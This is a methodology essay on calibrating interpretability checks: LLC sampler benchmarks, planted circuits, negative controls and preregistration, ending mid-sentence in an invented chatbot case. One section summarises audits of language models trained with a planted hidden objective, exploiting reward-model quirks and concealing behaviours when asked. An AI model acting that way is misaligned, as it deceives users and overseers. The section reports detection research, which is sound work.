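Deep linear networks are the main systems with known LLCs. The smallest is the two-weight network described earlier, which turns an input x into w₂w₁x. Suppose the right output is always zero and the average of x² is 1. The loss is then (w₁w₂)², and every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is a minimum.

To find the LLC at the origin, take the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. The loss is below ε wherever |w₁w₂| is below √ε, and the area of that region is

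V(ε) = 4√ε × [1 + ½ log(1/ε)]

The factor √ε sets the rate at which the area shrinks, so the LLC is 1/2. A count of parameters would have suggested 1.

Even a perfect sampler would not return 1/2. If all settings in the square are equally plausible beforehand, the exact posterior average gives, for large nβ,

λ̂ ≈ 1/2 − 1/[log(nβ) + 1.96]

With a million training examples this is 0.42, or 15% too low, and halving the error would take about a trillion examples. The shortfall comes from the logarithm in V(ε). It is usually negligible in a large network, where the LLC may be in the thousands, but in a tiny one it could easily look like a fault in the sampler.

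The LLC can also differ between weight settings that compute the same function. In a version where each weight is a 2 × 2 matrix, there are eight weights, and the target is still zero. If the first matrix is invertible and the second is zero, the loss rises when any of the second matrix's four entries moves away from zero, but small changes to the first matrix alone don't affect it. The LLC is therefore 4 × 1/2 = 2. If both matrices are zero, the LLC is 1.5, according to a formula that the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published in 2024.

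That formula gives the lowest LLC among all the minima. Lau and colleagues compared this value with estimates made at randomly chosen minima, where the true LLC could be higher. Their estimates followed the formula closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters, but a small discrepancy could have come from either sampling error or a real difference between minima.

### Five samplers against the exact answer

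Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing minima whose LLC they could calculate exactly. At the most degenerate minima, Aoyagi's formula applies at any size, and they tested networks in four classes from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. At other minima, which they call generic, the calculation requires solving a series of integer optimization problems. The number of problems grows so fast that they stopped at about 10,000 parameters.

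The samplers were plain SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size to each weight (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that add momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). Each ran one chain of 50,000 steps per network, with a million training examples, and the estimate used only the last tenth of the chain. The error was (true LLC − estimate)/true LLC, averaged over many networks.

Every sampler reached an average error of about zero at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD did so, a significant fraction of its chains diverged. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, their estimates varied less, and they more often put pairs of networks in the right order. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD because its failures are easy to notice. When its step size is too large, its loss trace spikes and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum by orders of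 magnitude, whereas AdamSGLD gets worse gradually.

An average error of zero "at some step size" is useful only to someone who knows the right answer, and on a language model the researcher has to choose the step size without it. The calibration should therefore test the whole procedure, including the rules for choosing settings and discarding chains. A rule for discarding chains is possible when the sampler fails visibly. On a small transformer trained on text, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over a range of step sizes and returned invalid numbers when the steps were too long, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates with no warning.

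The benchmark also shows how much a calibration can depend on the networks used for it. The table covers networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, the only sizes at which both kinds of minima could be tested.

| Sampler | Most degenerate minima | Generic minima |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Estimates too low, widely scattered | Accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | At most slightly too high | Consistently too high, less scattered |
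| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate | Accurate and more precise |

At this size the momentum samplers did best overall. At 100 million parameters, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did better than them at the most degenerate minima, though by a smaller margin than at 10 million. A researcher who chose a sampler based on the small networks would therefore have chosen the wrong one for those minima in the large networks. Nobody knows which samplers would do better at generic minima at 100 million parameters.

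Even when researchers don't know the right answer, they may know that certain changes to the model should not affect it. For instance, the rescaling of ReLU weights described earlier does not change the true LLC. Furman and Lau varied the size of such a rescaling over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same within sampling error. They had to adjust the sampler's steps by hand to match each rescaling, so the test is stronger evidence for the estimator than for any automatic way of tuning it.

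### Networks with a planted circuit

To test a circuit search method against a known answer, researchers have to build the circuit into the model. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights, so the program specifies the circuit. But most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and a search method that works there might exploit those zeros.

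In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to contain the same circuits. They assigned each step of the program to a component, such as an attention head. During training they overwrote the component's output with its value on another input, made the same swap in the program, and penalized the network if its answer differed from the program's. They also overwrote components with no assigned step and penalized any change in the network's output. Without this second penalty, components outside the circuit ended up affecting the answer.

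The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the names circuit. On the 16 main networks, a search that overwrites connections one at a time (ACDC) clearly did better than one that trains a switch for each component. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between them. Plain attribution patching did badly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. If so, the way they built the circuits into the networks put attribution patching at a disadvantage, and the result is weak evidence about how it performs on ordinary models.

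In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended the collection and trained a second neural network to recognize circuit connections. On 16 cases kept out of its training, its median AUROC was 0.946, where AUROC is the chance that a connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it. A method fitted separately to each case reached 0.950.

These scores make the methods look more accurate than they are, because circuits are sparse. A typical method with an AUROC of 0.95 can find 88% of the true connections if it also accepts 12% of the false ones. If 20 of a network's 1,000 connections belong to the circuit, the method would return about 18 correct connections and 120 wrong ones.

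The scores also calibrate methods of searching for a circuit, which is different from calibrating a check on a proposed circuit. To calibrate a faithfulness check, for example, a researcher could apply it to the planted circuit and to altered copies with a component missing or added, then count how often it accepts each. The results would also depend on which values replace the components' outputs. When Gupta and colleagues replaced outputs with averages, only components in the circuit had any effect, but when they used zeros, some components outside it did too. They planted the circuits using values from other inputs, so a check that uses the same replacement has an advantage it wouldn't have on a natural model.

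### Language models with a planted objective

For behaviour, the planted answer can be an objective that auditors have to find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known exercise. They trained a language model to please reward models even where users would not want the result. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. It also exploited the rest, which suggests that the training planted a general objective and not just a list of habits.

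Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had access to neither, did not. An audit of this kind can therefore succeed, but four attempts on one model are too few to estimate how often. Three successes in four are consistent with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. A calibration would also need models with no planted objective, to measure how often auditors report one anyway.

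*AuditBench* (2026) ran the test on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An AI agent audited the models with various sets of tools. Some tools that did well on their own failed to help the agent. Success also depended strongly on how the behaviour was planted. Behaviours taught through invented documents were easier to find than those taught through example conversations. Because the success rate varied so much between the two methods, neither rate is a safe guide to how well an audit would find behaviours that arise by accident.

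### What may not carry over to large models

Planted answers can be simpler than natural ones in ways that matter for a check. In a deep linear network, the LLC is half the codimension of the set of minima (the number of independent directions that lead out of the set). In general, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, half the codimension is only an upper limit. In the earlier example w₁²w₂⁴, the minima form two lines in a plane, so the linear-network rule would give 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. A sampler could therefore do well on every deep linear network without being tested on minima this flat.

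Planted circuits lack the backups that made the names circuit so hard to complete. The training penalizes backups because they would restore the original answer after a swap that should have changed it. The collection also favours programs that training can install cleanly, because Tan and colleagues tried to plant 30 further circuits and kept only the 8 that passed their check. Gupta and colleagues accept that their networks are very small and perform one task each. They present the collection as a minimum standard, so that a method that fails on it should not be trusted on a large model. That seems right, and it makes a failure on a planted circuit more informative than a success.

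Choosing the sampler's settings is a separate problem. Lau and colleagues retuned their sampler for each model size. They hope that a known recipe for carrying training settings from small networks to large ones might help, but they leave this to future work. For one fixed model, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* found a log-linear relationship between the pull γ and the estimated LLC at every step size tried, so an error measured at one γ may not hold at another.

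In practice, nobody has calibrated the sampler that Urdshals and colleagues used to produce estimates for their largest language models. It was a version of SGLD similar to the one that did best in the benchmark, but they used a pull 300 times as strong as the benchmark's, gave the loss about 2,400 times less weight and ran chains a five-hundredth as long. The largest of those models was also 69 times the size of the largest linear network.

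Error may also grow with model size, and not necessarily at a steady rate. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, SGLD chains with standard settings left the neighbourhood they were supposed to measure. A small error on small models would not have predicted this failure.

### Plotting disagreement against size

The most direct way to look for growing error is to plot it. The horizontal axis is the number of parameters on a logarithmic scale. The vertical axis is the relative disagreement:

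(substitute's estimate − formal estimate) / formal estimate

The researcher should test several models at each size and choose the settings by one rule fixed in advance. The first plot should show the disagreement with its sign, since errors in opposite directions could otherwise average out or look like a trend. It should also show how much disagreement sampling noise alone would produce, which the researcher can estimate from two independent runs of the formal check. If noise produces 2%, a flat line at 2% could hide a real error that is growing. A second plot should show the share of runs that diverged, because removing them can make the line look flat while the method is failing.

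If the disagreement always has the same sign and clearly exceeds the noise, you can plot its size on a logarithmic scale too, where steady proportional growth is a straight line. Suppose the disagreement is 1% at a thousand parameters, 2% at ten thousand and 4% at a hundred thousand. It doubles with each tenfold increase in parameters, so the line reaches 64% at a billion. Now suppose each of the three points has a standard error of about a quarter of its value. The 95% interval for the line at a billion parameters then runs from about 13% to 320%. The three measurements therefore can't show whether the method is usable at that size, even if the line really is straight.

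Often there is no reason to expect the trend to be straight. Extrapolation is unjustified if the settings changed between sizes in a way the rule doesn't cover, or if the small models are linear networks and the large one is a transformer. It is also unjustified if the formal check was close to failing on the largest models, since the disagreement there may come from errors in the formal check. A line fitted to small errors also cannot predict a threshold, such as the size at which chains begin to leave the valley.

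A researcher can test the extrapolation before relying on it by fitting the line without the largest size and predicting the result at that size. Deep linear networks allow this test up to 100 million parameters, at least for the most degenerate minima. If the prediction fails, extrapolating further is ruled out, and even a success supports perhaps one more step of the same length.

An even better calibration point would be one inside the large model, such as one of the Pythia-1B components on which Ji and colleagues ran a full Metropolis test. Running the substitute check on the same component, with the same target distribution and inputs, would measure the substitute's error in the real, full-size network. Extrapolating from one component to the whole model would still be a large step, but it would no longer depend on a linear network or a planted circuit resembling a language model.

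## Telling a justified substitution from an excuse

A well-calibrated check can still mislead if the researcher picked it because another check had failed. Suppose a team estimates a local learning coefficient, gets an R-hat of 1.3 and decides that R-hat is too strict for a network of this size. The team then looks for a statistic on which the same chains look fine, and reports only that one. Every sentence in the paper may be true, but a reader who sees only the second statistic will trust the chains too much.

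This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Carroll and colleagues replaced the Geweke statistic after seeing its values, said so openly, and had a sensible argument for it. But people who need a sensible argument for replacing a diagnostic can nearly always find one.

### When the failed check really was the wrong one

Some diagnostics reject measurements over harmless errors. A test for exact agreement with a target detects smaller and smaller deviations as the number of draws or parameters grows. The Metropolis test, for example, would reject almost every move of a billion-parameter walk whose average loss is less than 1% off. If researchers could never drop a failed check, they would have to throw away good measurements, most of all for large models.

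The LLC benchmark built by Hitchcock and Hoogland is about as well justified as a substitution can be. Anyone can tell from the shape of the loss, without running a sampler, that the usual convergence theorems don't apply to deep networks, so the reason for the substitution didn't depend on the new test's results. The test could also give unfavorable results, as it did for plain SGLD.

*Exact Schur-Sylvester Dimensionality Reductions for Non-Smooth Stochastic Complexity and Manifold Sampling* (2026) shows how easily a substitution can become an excuse. It samples a statistical model with four chains and tracks a score for the model's complexity. Each chain stayed at a different value of the score for long stretches, so R-hat became very large. The paper calls this a "numerical artifact" and switches to the rank-based R-hat, which was infinite. It then interprets the infinite value as real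 trapping, and cites an R-hat near 1.00 for the fitted model's error as confirmation that the continuous parameters still mix.

The paper discloses all three results, so a reader can work out that the chains never agreed on the complexity score, which would be impossible from the 1.00 alone. The first value was hardly an artifact, since R-hat is meant to detect chains stuck at different values.

### What a pass is worth after several attempts

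Suppose a check passes 90% of good measurements and 10% of bad ones. A pass is then nine times as likely for a good measurement as for a bad one (a likelihood ratio of 9). If the measurement was equally likely to be good or bad before the check, a pass raises the probability that it is good to 90%.

Now suppose the researcher has five independent checks of this quality and reports whichever one passes. The chance that a bad measurement fails all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of bad measurements pass at least one. Nearly all good measurements do too. The likelihood ratio falls to 1/0.41, or about 2.4, and a 50% prior probability that the measurement is good rises only to 71%.

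The table shows how much depends on what the reader learns.

| What the reader learns | Good measurements | Bad measurements | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being good, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one planned check passed | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| At least one of five passed | over 99.9% | 41% | 2.4 | 71% |
| The planned check failed, but at least one of four others passed | 10% | 31% | 0.32 | 24% |
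| A particular check passed and the other four failed | 0.009% | 6.6% | 1/729 | 0.1% |

The third row describes the excuse, in which a researcher whose check fails tries up to four more until one passes. Even with that pass, the measurement is less credible than it was before any checks. If the researcher tries only one replacement and it passes, the failure and the pass cancel exactly, and the measurement is as credible as it was at the start.

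These figures assume that the old check was as informative as the new ones, which is usually the point in dispute. If the old check fails nearly all good measurements as well as bad ones, its failure is little evidence against this one, and the replacement's ratio of 9 still applies. The researcher can test how often the old check fails good measurements by running it on measurements known to be good on other grounds, such as LLC estimates for networks whose true LLC is known.

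Correlation between the checks also changes the numbers. If all five always give the same result, picking the best one does no harm and the ratio stays at 9, but five passes are then no stronger evidence than one. If the five checks give one shared result half the time and independent results otherwise, about 25% of bad measurements pass at least one, and the ratio is 3.7. In the worst case, the checks have different blind spots, so no bad measurement passes more than one. Up to half of all bad measurements could then pass a check, and the ratio would drop to 2.

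Even this assessment may overstate the value of a check designed after seeing the data, because a researcher who can choose both the statistic and the threshold can get almost any measurement to pass.

### Four questions to ask

A reason for substituting another check is more credible if the researcher could have given it before seeing the result. "The weights would take 36 terabytes per chain" and "the theorem assumes a strongly convex loss" are true however the chains behave. People usually think of "the statistic is too sensitive" only after a failure. It may still be correct, but then it should lead to a new prediction. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, provides a good example. Some of its fits had divergent transitions, moves on which the sampler's numerical error becomes very large, though never more than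 six in 4,000 draws. Four of its 20 fits also had an R-hat above the limit of 1.01. The researchers suspected that the divergences came from the step size and were harmless. They refitted all 20 conditions, not just the flagged ones, with a stricter sampler, which could have shown that they were wrong. They still based the paper on the original draws, so the refit could not replace a bad result unnoticed.

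One way to tell a justified substitution from an excuse is to ask whether the researcher would have reported a pass on the old check as support. If an R-hat of 1.005 would have gone into the paper as evidence of convergence, an R-hat of 1.3 is evidence against it. Whenever a pass would raise the probability that a measurement is good, a failure has to lower it, though the two effects can differ greatly in size. If a check passes 1% of good measurements and 0.01% of bad ones, a pass is strong evidence that a measurement is good, but a failure is almost no evidence that it is bad. A researcher can therefore call a check too strict and still count a pass as support, but only with some evidence that good measurements usually fail it.

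A substitute check is evidence only if it could have failed, so it is weaker when the researcher has already used it to choose the settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* rejects sampler settings if the loss traces spike, fail to level off, or level off at different heights in different chains. It then applies the same criteria to the final runs. A pass was therefore almost guaranteed at the checkpoints used for tuning, but it provides some evidence at the other checkpoints, where the chains could still have failed.

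*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) requires its LLC estimates to meet fixed thresholds: an R-hat of at most 1.10 and an effective sample size of at least 25 per chain. It flags calibrations that fail and makes no claims from them. This is better than judging traces by eye, but each calibration tries a grid of 25 combinations of step size and pull, so a bad one could pass by chance. If every combination were bad, and each independently had a 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 93% of the time. The real figure should be lower because neighbouring settings behave alike. A further run with the chosen settings and about nine times as many steps gives some protection against a chance pass.

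A justified substitute should catch errors that someone inserts on purpose. A researcher can freeze one chain, start another from the wrong checkpoint, or lengthen the steps until the estimate is known to be off. For an influence study, they can shuffle the scores among the training documents, and for a circuit, they can leave out a component that matters. The share of these sabotaged measurements that pass the new check gives an estimate of the 10% in the arithmetic above, which is otherwise a guess. The inserted errors should include the kind that the old check was good at finding. If R-hat failed because the chains disagreed, a replacement that can't detect disagreeing chains just leaves that problem undetected.

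Researchers cannot answer any of these questions by pointing to a plausible result. Ji and colleagues obtained SGLD estimates from chains far outside the intended region, and those estimates still had a correlation of 0.75 with the model's learning.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A negative control is a case where the effect is absent, so a method that detects the effect there is unreliable. For a method meant to show what a network has learned, the obvious control is a network with random weights.

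Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this kind of test well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. They randomized the weights of trained classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar-looking pictures.

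Yona and Greenfeld then argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the check itself was faulty, because the test images mostly showed a single object in the centre. A random network may highlight that object because nothing else is there, and the correct map highlights it too. They built tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's, for example by placing an espresso beside a baboon and training the network to name the espresso. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

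Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that these checks can pass a meaningless map and fail an accurate one. They proved that maps of pure noise get close to the best possible score, because two noise maps have nothing in common. They also showed that an accurate map may fail because randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the map should show the grass as irrelevant both before and after the upper layers are randomized. In a separate test, which covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients.

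I think most of these objections are good even though they came after the result, because they included a proof or an experiment that Guided Backpropagation could have failed again.

They do not fully vindicate the method, since its maps of ordinary photographs still look much the same for a trained network and a random one. Passing the original test had meanwhile become a selling point, as the title of *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows. Because noise also passes the test, a pass alone is only weak evidence in a method's favor.

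Researchers have since found the same problem in newer methods, such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the descriptions by how well they predicted where each feature was active. Scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, although the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one.

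Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model random noise in place of each word. The scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method could give a bad result. They suggest that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input text, and that the autoencoder may describe this structure correctly. The comparison with random networks therefore counts against the claim that training created the features, but not the claim that the features describe the activations. A different measure did distinguish trained models from random ones. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of words, while the random models' features stayed tied to one or a few.

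Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. Their baselines fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour, against 0.72. One baseline is less random than it sounds, because it lets each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. The paper's test on artificial data, which had 3,200 known features of varying frequency, doesn't have this weakness. In that test, three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

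Methods that intervene on a network can also succeed when the network has not been trained. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a test that matches a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, then checks whether swapping those states has the predicted effect. When the matching was flexible enough, the predictions were right more than 80% of the time in randomly initialized networks. For the names task, the researchers found near-perfect matchings in untrained Pythia models.

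*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It proposes running the whole analysis on B randomized networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Twenty randomized networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Chance was the wrong baseline in two demonstrations. In the first, simple readouts of the language model BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer, but at no layer could the researchers statistically distinguish them from readouts of 100 randomly reinitialized copies. In the second, a readout of place names from a small Pythia model predicted their latitude and longitude. Most of this ability was already present in the model's word embeddings, before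 any layers had processed them, and the trained layers added only a little.

### An LLC that drifted without a transition

In a 2026 web forum post, a researcher reported a negative control for the LLC, run on a toy model that squeezes several features through a two-dimensional bottleneck. At the model's usual setting, the effective rank of its weights (roughly, how many of the two dimensions it uses) can jump late in training from about 1.81 to 2.00. Of 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, only about a quarter showed a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

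The control used denser data, with a sparsity of 0.3 instead of 0.7. At that sparsity, the network keeps exactly two features and goes through no such transition, but its LLC drifted about three times as much over training as at the usual setting. The researcher concluded that LLC drift mostly reflects general changes during training and cannot by itself show that a circuit is forming.

That conclusion seems right for drift, though the factor of three needs some caution. If sparsity means, as usual, the chance that a feature is absent, each feature is present 70% of the time in the control and 30% of the time at the usual setting. The losses are therefore on different scales, which can affect practical LLC estimates. Runs at the usual setting that never jumped would be a closer control, because they share the same data. The experiment also covers only one tiny network. But it shows that a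 monitoring team needs to know how much the LLC moves when nothing of interest happens, and the team can't learn that from the curve of a single successful run.

### Committing before the result

The simplest protection is to write down the check, its threshold and the response to a failure before the main run. Ji and colleagues set in advance their limits for R-hat and effective sample size, and the rule for extending chains that missed them. Only the sampling diagnostics could trigger an extension, so chains could not be extended just because an estimate disagreed with the circuit.

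Blind analysis hides the result from whoever judges the check. A colleague could shuffle the checkpoint labels, so that the analyst decides which chains to discard without knowing which decision would help the hypothesis. The colleague could instead add a secret constant to all the losses from a checkpoint. This shift does not affect R-hat or the Geweke statistic, so the analyst can still use them, but it does change the relative percentage difference, which requires shuffled labels.

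Publishing every failed run protects readers even when nobody planned ahead. In the earlier table, "at least one of five passed" and "one passed and four failed" can describe the same study, but the first raises the probability that the measurement is good, while the second nearly rules it out. Readers can see where the failures cluster in Ji and colleagues' temperature sweep only because the paper reports every target.

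Mixed evidence from other sciences suggests that such commitments help. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers increasingly had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration is a plausible cause, but ordinary care for heart patients also improved over those decades, which may have left less benefit for new treatments to add.

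*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 standard psychology papers with 71 registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, but that alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

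Preregistration without the journal's commitment has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered psychology studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects than similar studies without a plan, although they had larger samples and more often included an advance calculation of the sample size needed. This may mean that a written plan improves a study's design but does little about the pressure to publish positive results. If so, for a substitute check, the promise to report failures would be at least as important as writing the plan in advance. None of these studies tested blind analysis.

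### Room for exploration

Researchers who are still looking for ideas may find these requirements stifling. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated rap song about interpretability on a Stanford website, mocks the field for worrying about methods and minor setbacks. The complaint has merit because nobody knows early in a project which quantity is worth measuring, and a researcher who had to fix every threshold first might never look at an odd result that turns out to matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work from its demands, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them.

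Strict planning may also reduce originality less than people fear. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

The exemption holds only while the claim is exploratory. A team can try six diagnostics on a few checkpoints of Pythia-1B, choose the one that seems most sensible, and report that they chose it this way. They can then fix the check and its threshold and apply it to the well over a hundred checkpoints they haven't looked at. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so a model trained from a different random seed would be a harder test. If the check passes there, it no longer matters much that the team first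 thought of it after a failure.

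## Choosing, sizing and reporting a substitute check

A check that a team fixed in advance can still be useless if it looks for the wrong error or is too small to find the right one. A researcher can avoid both problems by working in this order:

1. Write down the claim and the smallest error that would change it.
2. List the ways the measurement could be wrong by that much.
3. Match each possible error to a check that could detect it.
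4. Set a threshold for each check and decide what a failure will mean.
5. Spend the budget, starting with cheap checks that could sink the claim.
6. Report every result, and list the errors that nobody tested for.

An easy mistake is to start at step 3 with whichever check the software already provides, and then claim whatever that check seems to support.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. A company's chatbot has 10 billion parameters and recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller in reply to 200 of 2,000 test questions. Its engineers have ranked the 200,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on those answers. They have also found a circuit of 2,000 connections, out of about a million, that seems to produce the answers. They would like to make two claims:

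- Deleting the 1,000 highest-ranked documents and repeating the fine-tuning would at least halve the rate of dangerous answers.
- Nothing outside the circuit contributes to the dangerous answers, so a monitor that reads only the circuit can catch nearly all of them.

If the rate stayed above 5%, the company would rewrite the documents instead of deleting them. It would rely on the monitor alone only if the monitor missed fewer than one dangerous answer in 20, so a route outside the circuit that produces 10 of the 200 answers would be enough to change the second claim.

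One fine-tuning run takes 20 GPU-hours, so leave-one-out retraining would take 4 million. Overwriting one connection and rerunning all 2,000 questions takes 30 seconds, so testing every connection would take about 8,300 GPU-hours. The engineers have 1,000, and they plan these checks:

| Possible error | Check | Passes if | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another route produces some of the answers | Overwrite the whole circuit | At most 10 of the 200 dangerous answers remain | 0.01 |
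| A single connection outside the circuit matters | Overwrite 30,000 of them, one at a time | None changes 10 or more answers | 250 |
| The monitor works only on the questions used to build it | Run it on 200 new dangerous answers | It flags at least 196, with 1% false alarms | Under 1 |
| Deleting the documents does too little | Delete them and fine-tune with five random seeds | The 95% interval for the new rate is below 5% | 100 |
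| Other documents would do as well | Repeat with random documents, textually similar ones and the full data | The influence ranking does best | 300 |

The monitor has to flag 196 of the 200 answers, rather than 190, because the sample is small. If it missed 10, or 5%, its true miss rate could easily be 8%. With four misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is just under 5%.

### How many connections to test

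Suppose the engineers test only 300 connections, drawn at random from those outside the circuit, and none has an effect. If 1% of the connections mattered, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the share that matter is therefore about 1%, so about 10,000 connections in a million could still matter.

In general, the bound is 3 divided by the number of draws. The engineers plan 30,000 draws because it takes that many to lower the bound to 100 connections. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for any confidence level, for small medical trials in which no patient has been harmed.

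Drug researchers have long had to interpret such zeros. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. A test of a circuit can also miss effects. If overwriting connections detects only 80% of those that matter, for example because of the replacement values, the bound from 300 draws with no effect rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the test detects every connection that matters and one of the 300 draws shows an effect, the bound is about 1.6%.

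The bound also covers only connections that matter on their own, and the AtP* bound has the same limitation. A million connections form half a trillion pairs, and testing them all at 30 seconds each would take one processor nearly half a million years. The engineers therefore need the check that overwrites the whole circuit, which would show that a backup exists but not identify it.

### When to sample by estimated importance

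Sampling connections in proportion to their estimated importance helps if the estimates are roughly right. Suppose only 100 of the million connections matter. A uniform sample of 300 includes at least one of them 3% of the time. Now suppose attribution patching gives equal scores to 10,000 connections, including all 100 that matter, and those scores make up half of the total estimated importance. A weighted sample of 300 includes at least one of the 100 about 78% of the time.

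If a weighted sample finds nothing, the 1% bound means that the connections that matter hold at most 1% of the total estimated importance, not that they make up at most 1% of all connections. This is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the estimates that the engineers are trying to check. If saturation had given the 100 connections scores of only a hundredth of the average, the weighted sample would find one of them about once in 3,000 attempts, and the uniform sample would be far better. A sensible plan is to draw part of the sample each way and report the two bounds separately.

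### How many models to retrain

The engineers' claim concerns one group of documents, so they can test it by deleting that group. If they claimed that their scores predict the effect of changing the data in general, they would need a test like the linear datamodeling score, which correlates predicted and measured losses across models retrained on random subsets of the data. The table shows how the score's precision depends on the number of retrained models.

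| Retrained models | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 | Smallest correlation distinguishable from zero | GPU-hours in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.44 | 400 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| 220 | 0.39 to 0.59 | 0.13 | 4,400 |

With 20 models, the same result could come from either a nearly useless method or an excellent one. The intervals are for an ordinary correlation on one query, and those for a rank correlation are slightly wider. Averaging over many queries helps only to a limited extent, because all the queries use the same retrained models and so share the same random-seed effects.

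The random seed also limits how high the correlation can go. If half of the variation in measured loss comes from the seed, even perfect scores can correlate with it at only about 0.71. Retraining each subset twice and averaging the losses raises this limit to 0.82. Researchers can also use the two sets of runs to estimate the limit, because the correlation between them is roughly the square of the limit for a single set. Researchers who find a correlation of 0.4 need to know whether the limit was 0.45 or 0.95 before they attribute the low correlation to the method.

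### What the engineers find and report

The engineers start with the check that takes 30 seconds. After they overwrite the whole circuit, 70 of the 200 dangerous answers remain, which is more than their limit of 10.

The engineers had planned to count a pass in the circuit's favour, so they have to count the failure against it. This holds even though overwriting 2,000 connections at once may put the network in states it never normally reaches, and the 70 answers may come from a backup that is usually idle. The monitor also flags only 150 of the 200 new dangerous answers. The engineers withdraw the claim that nothing else contributes, and cancel the 250-hour test of single connections, which could only have supported that claim.

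The claim about the documents does better. Fine-tuning without the 1,000 highest-ranked documents reduces the rate of dangerous answers to 3.6%, compared with 7.2% for documents chosen by text similarity and 9.9% for random ones. The engineers' final report, also invented, reads:

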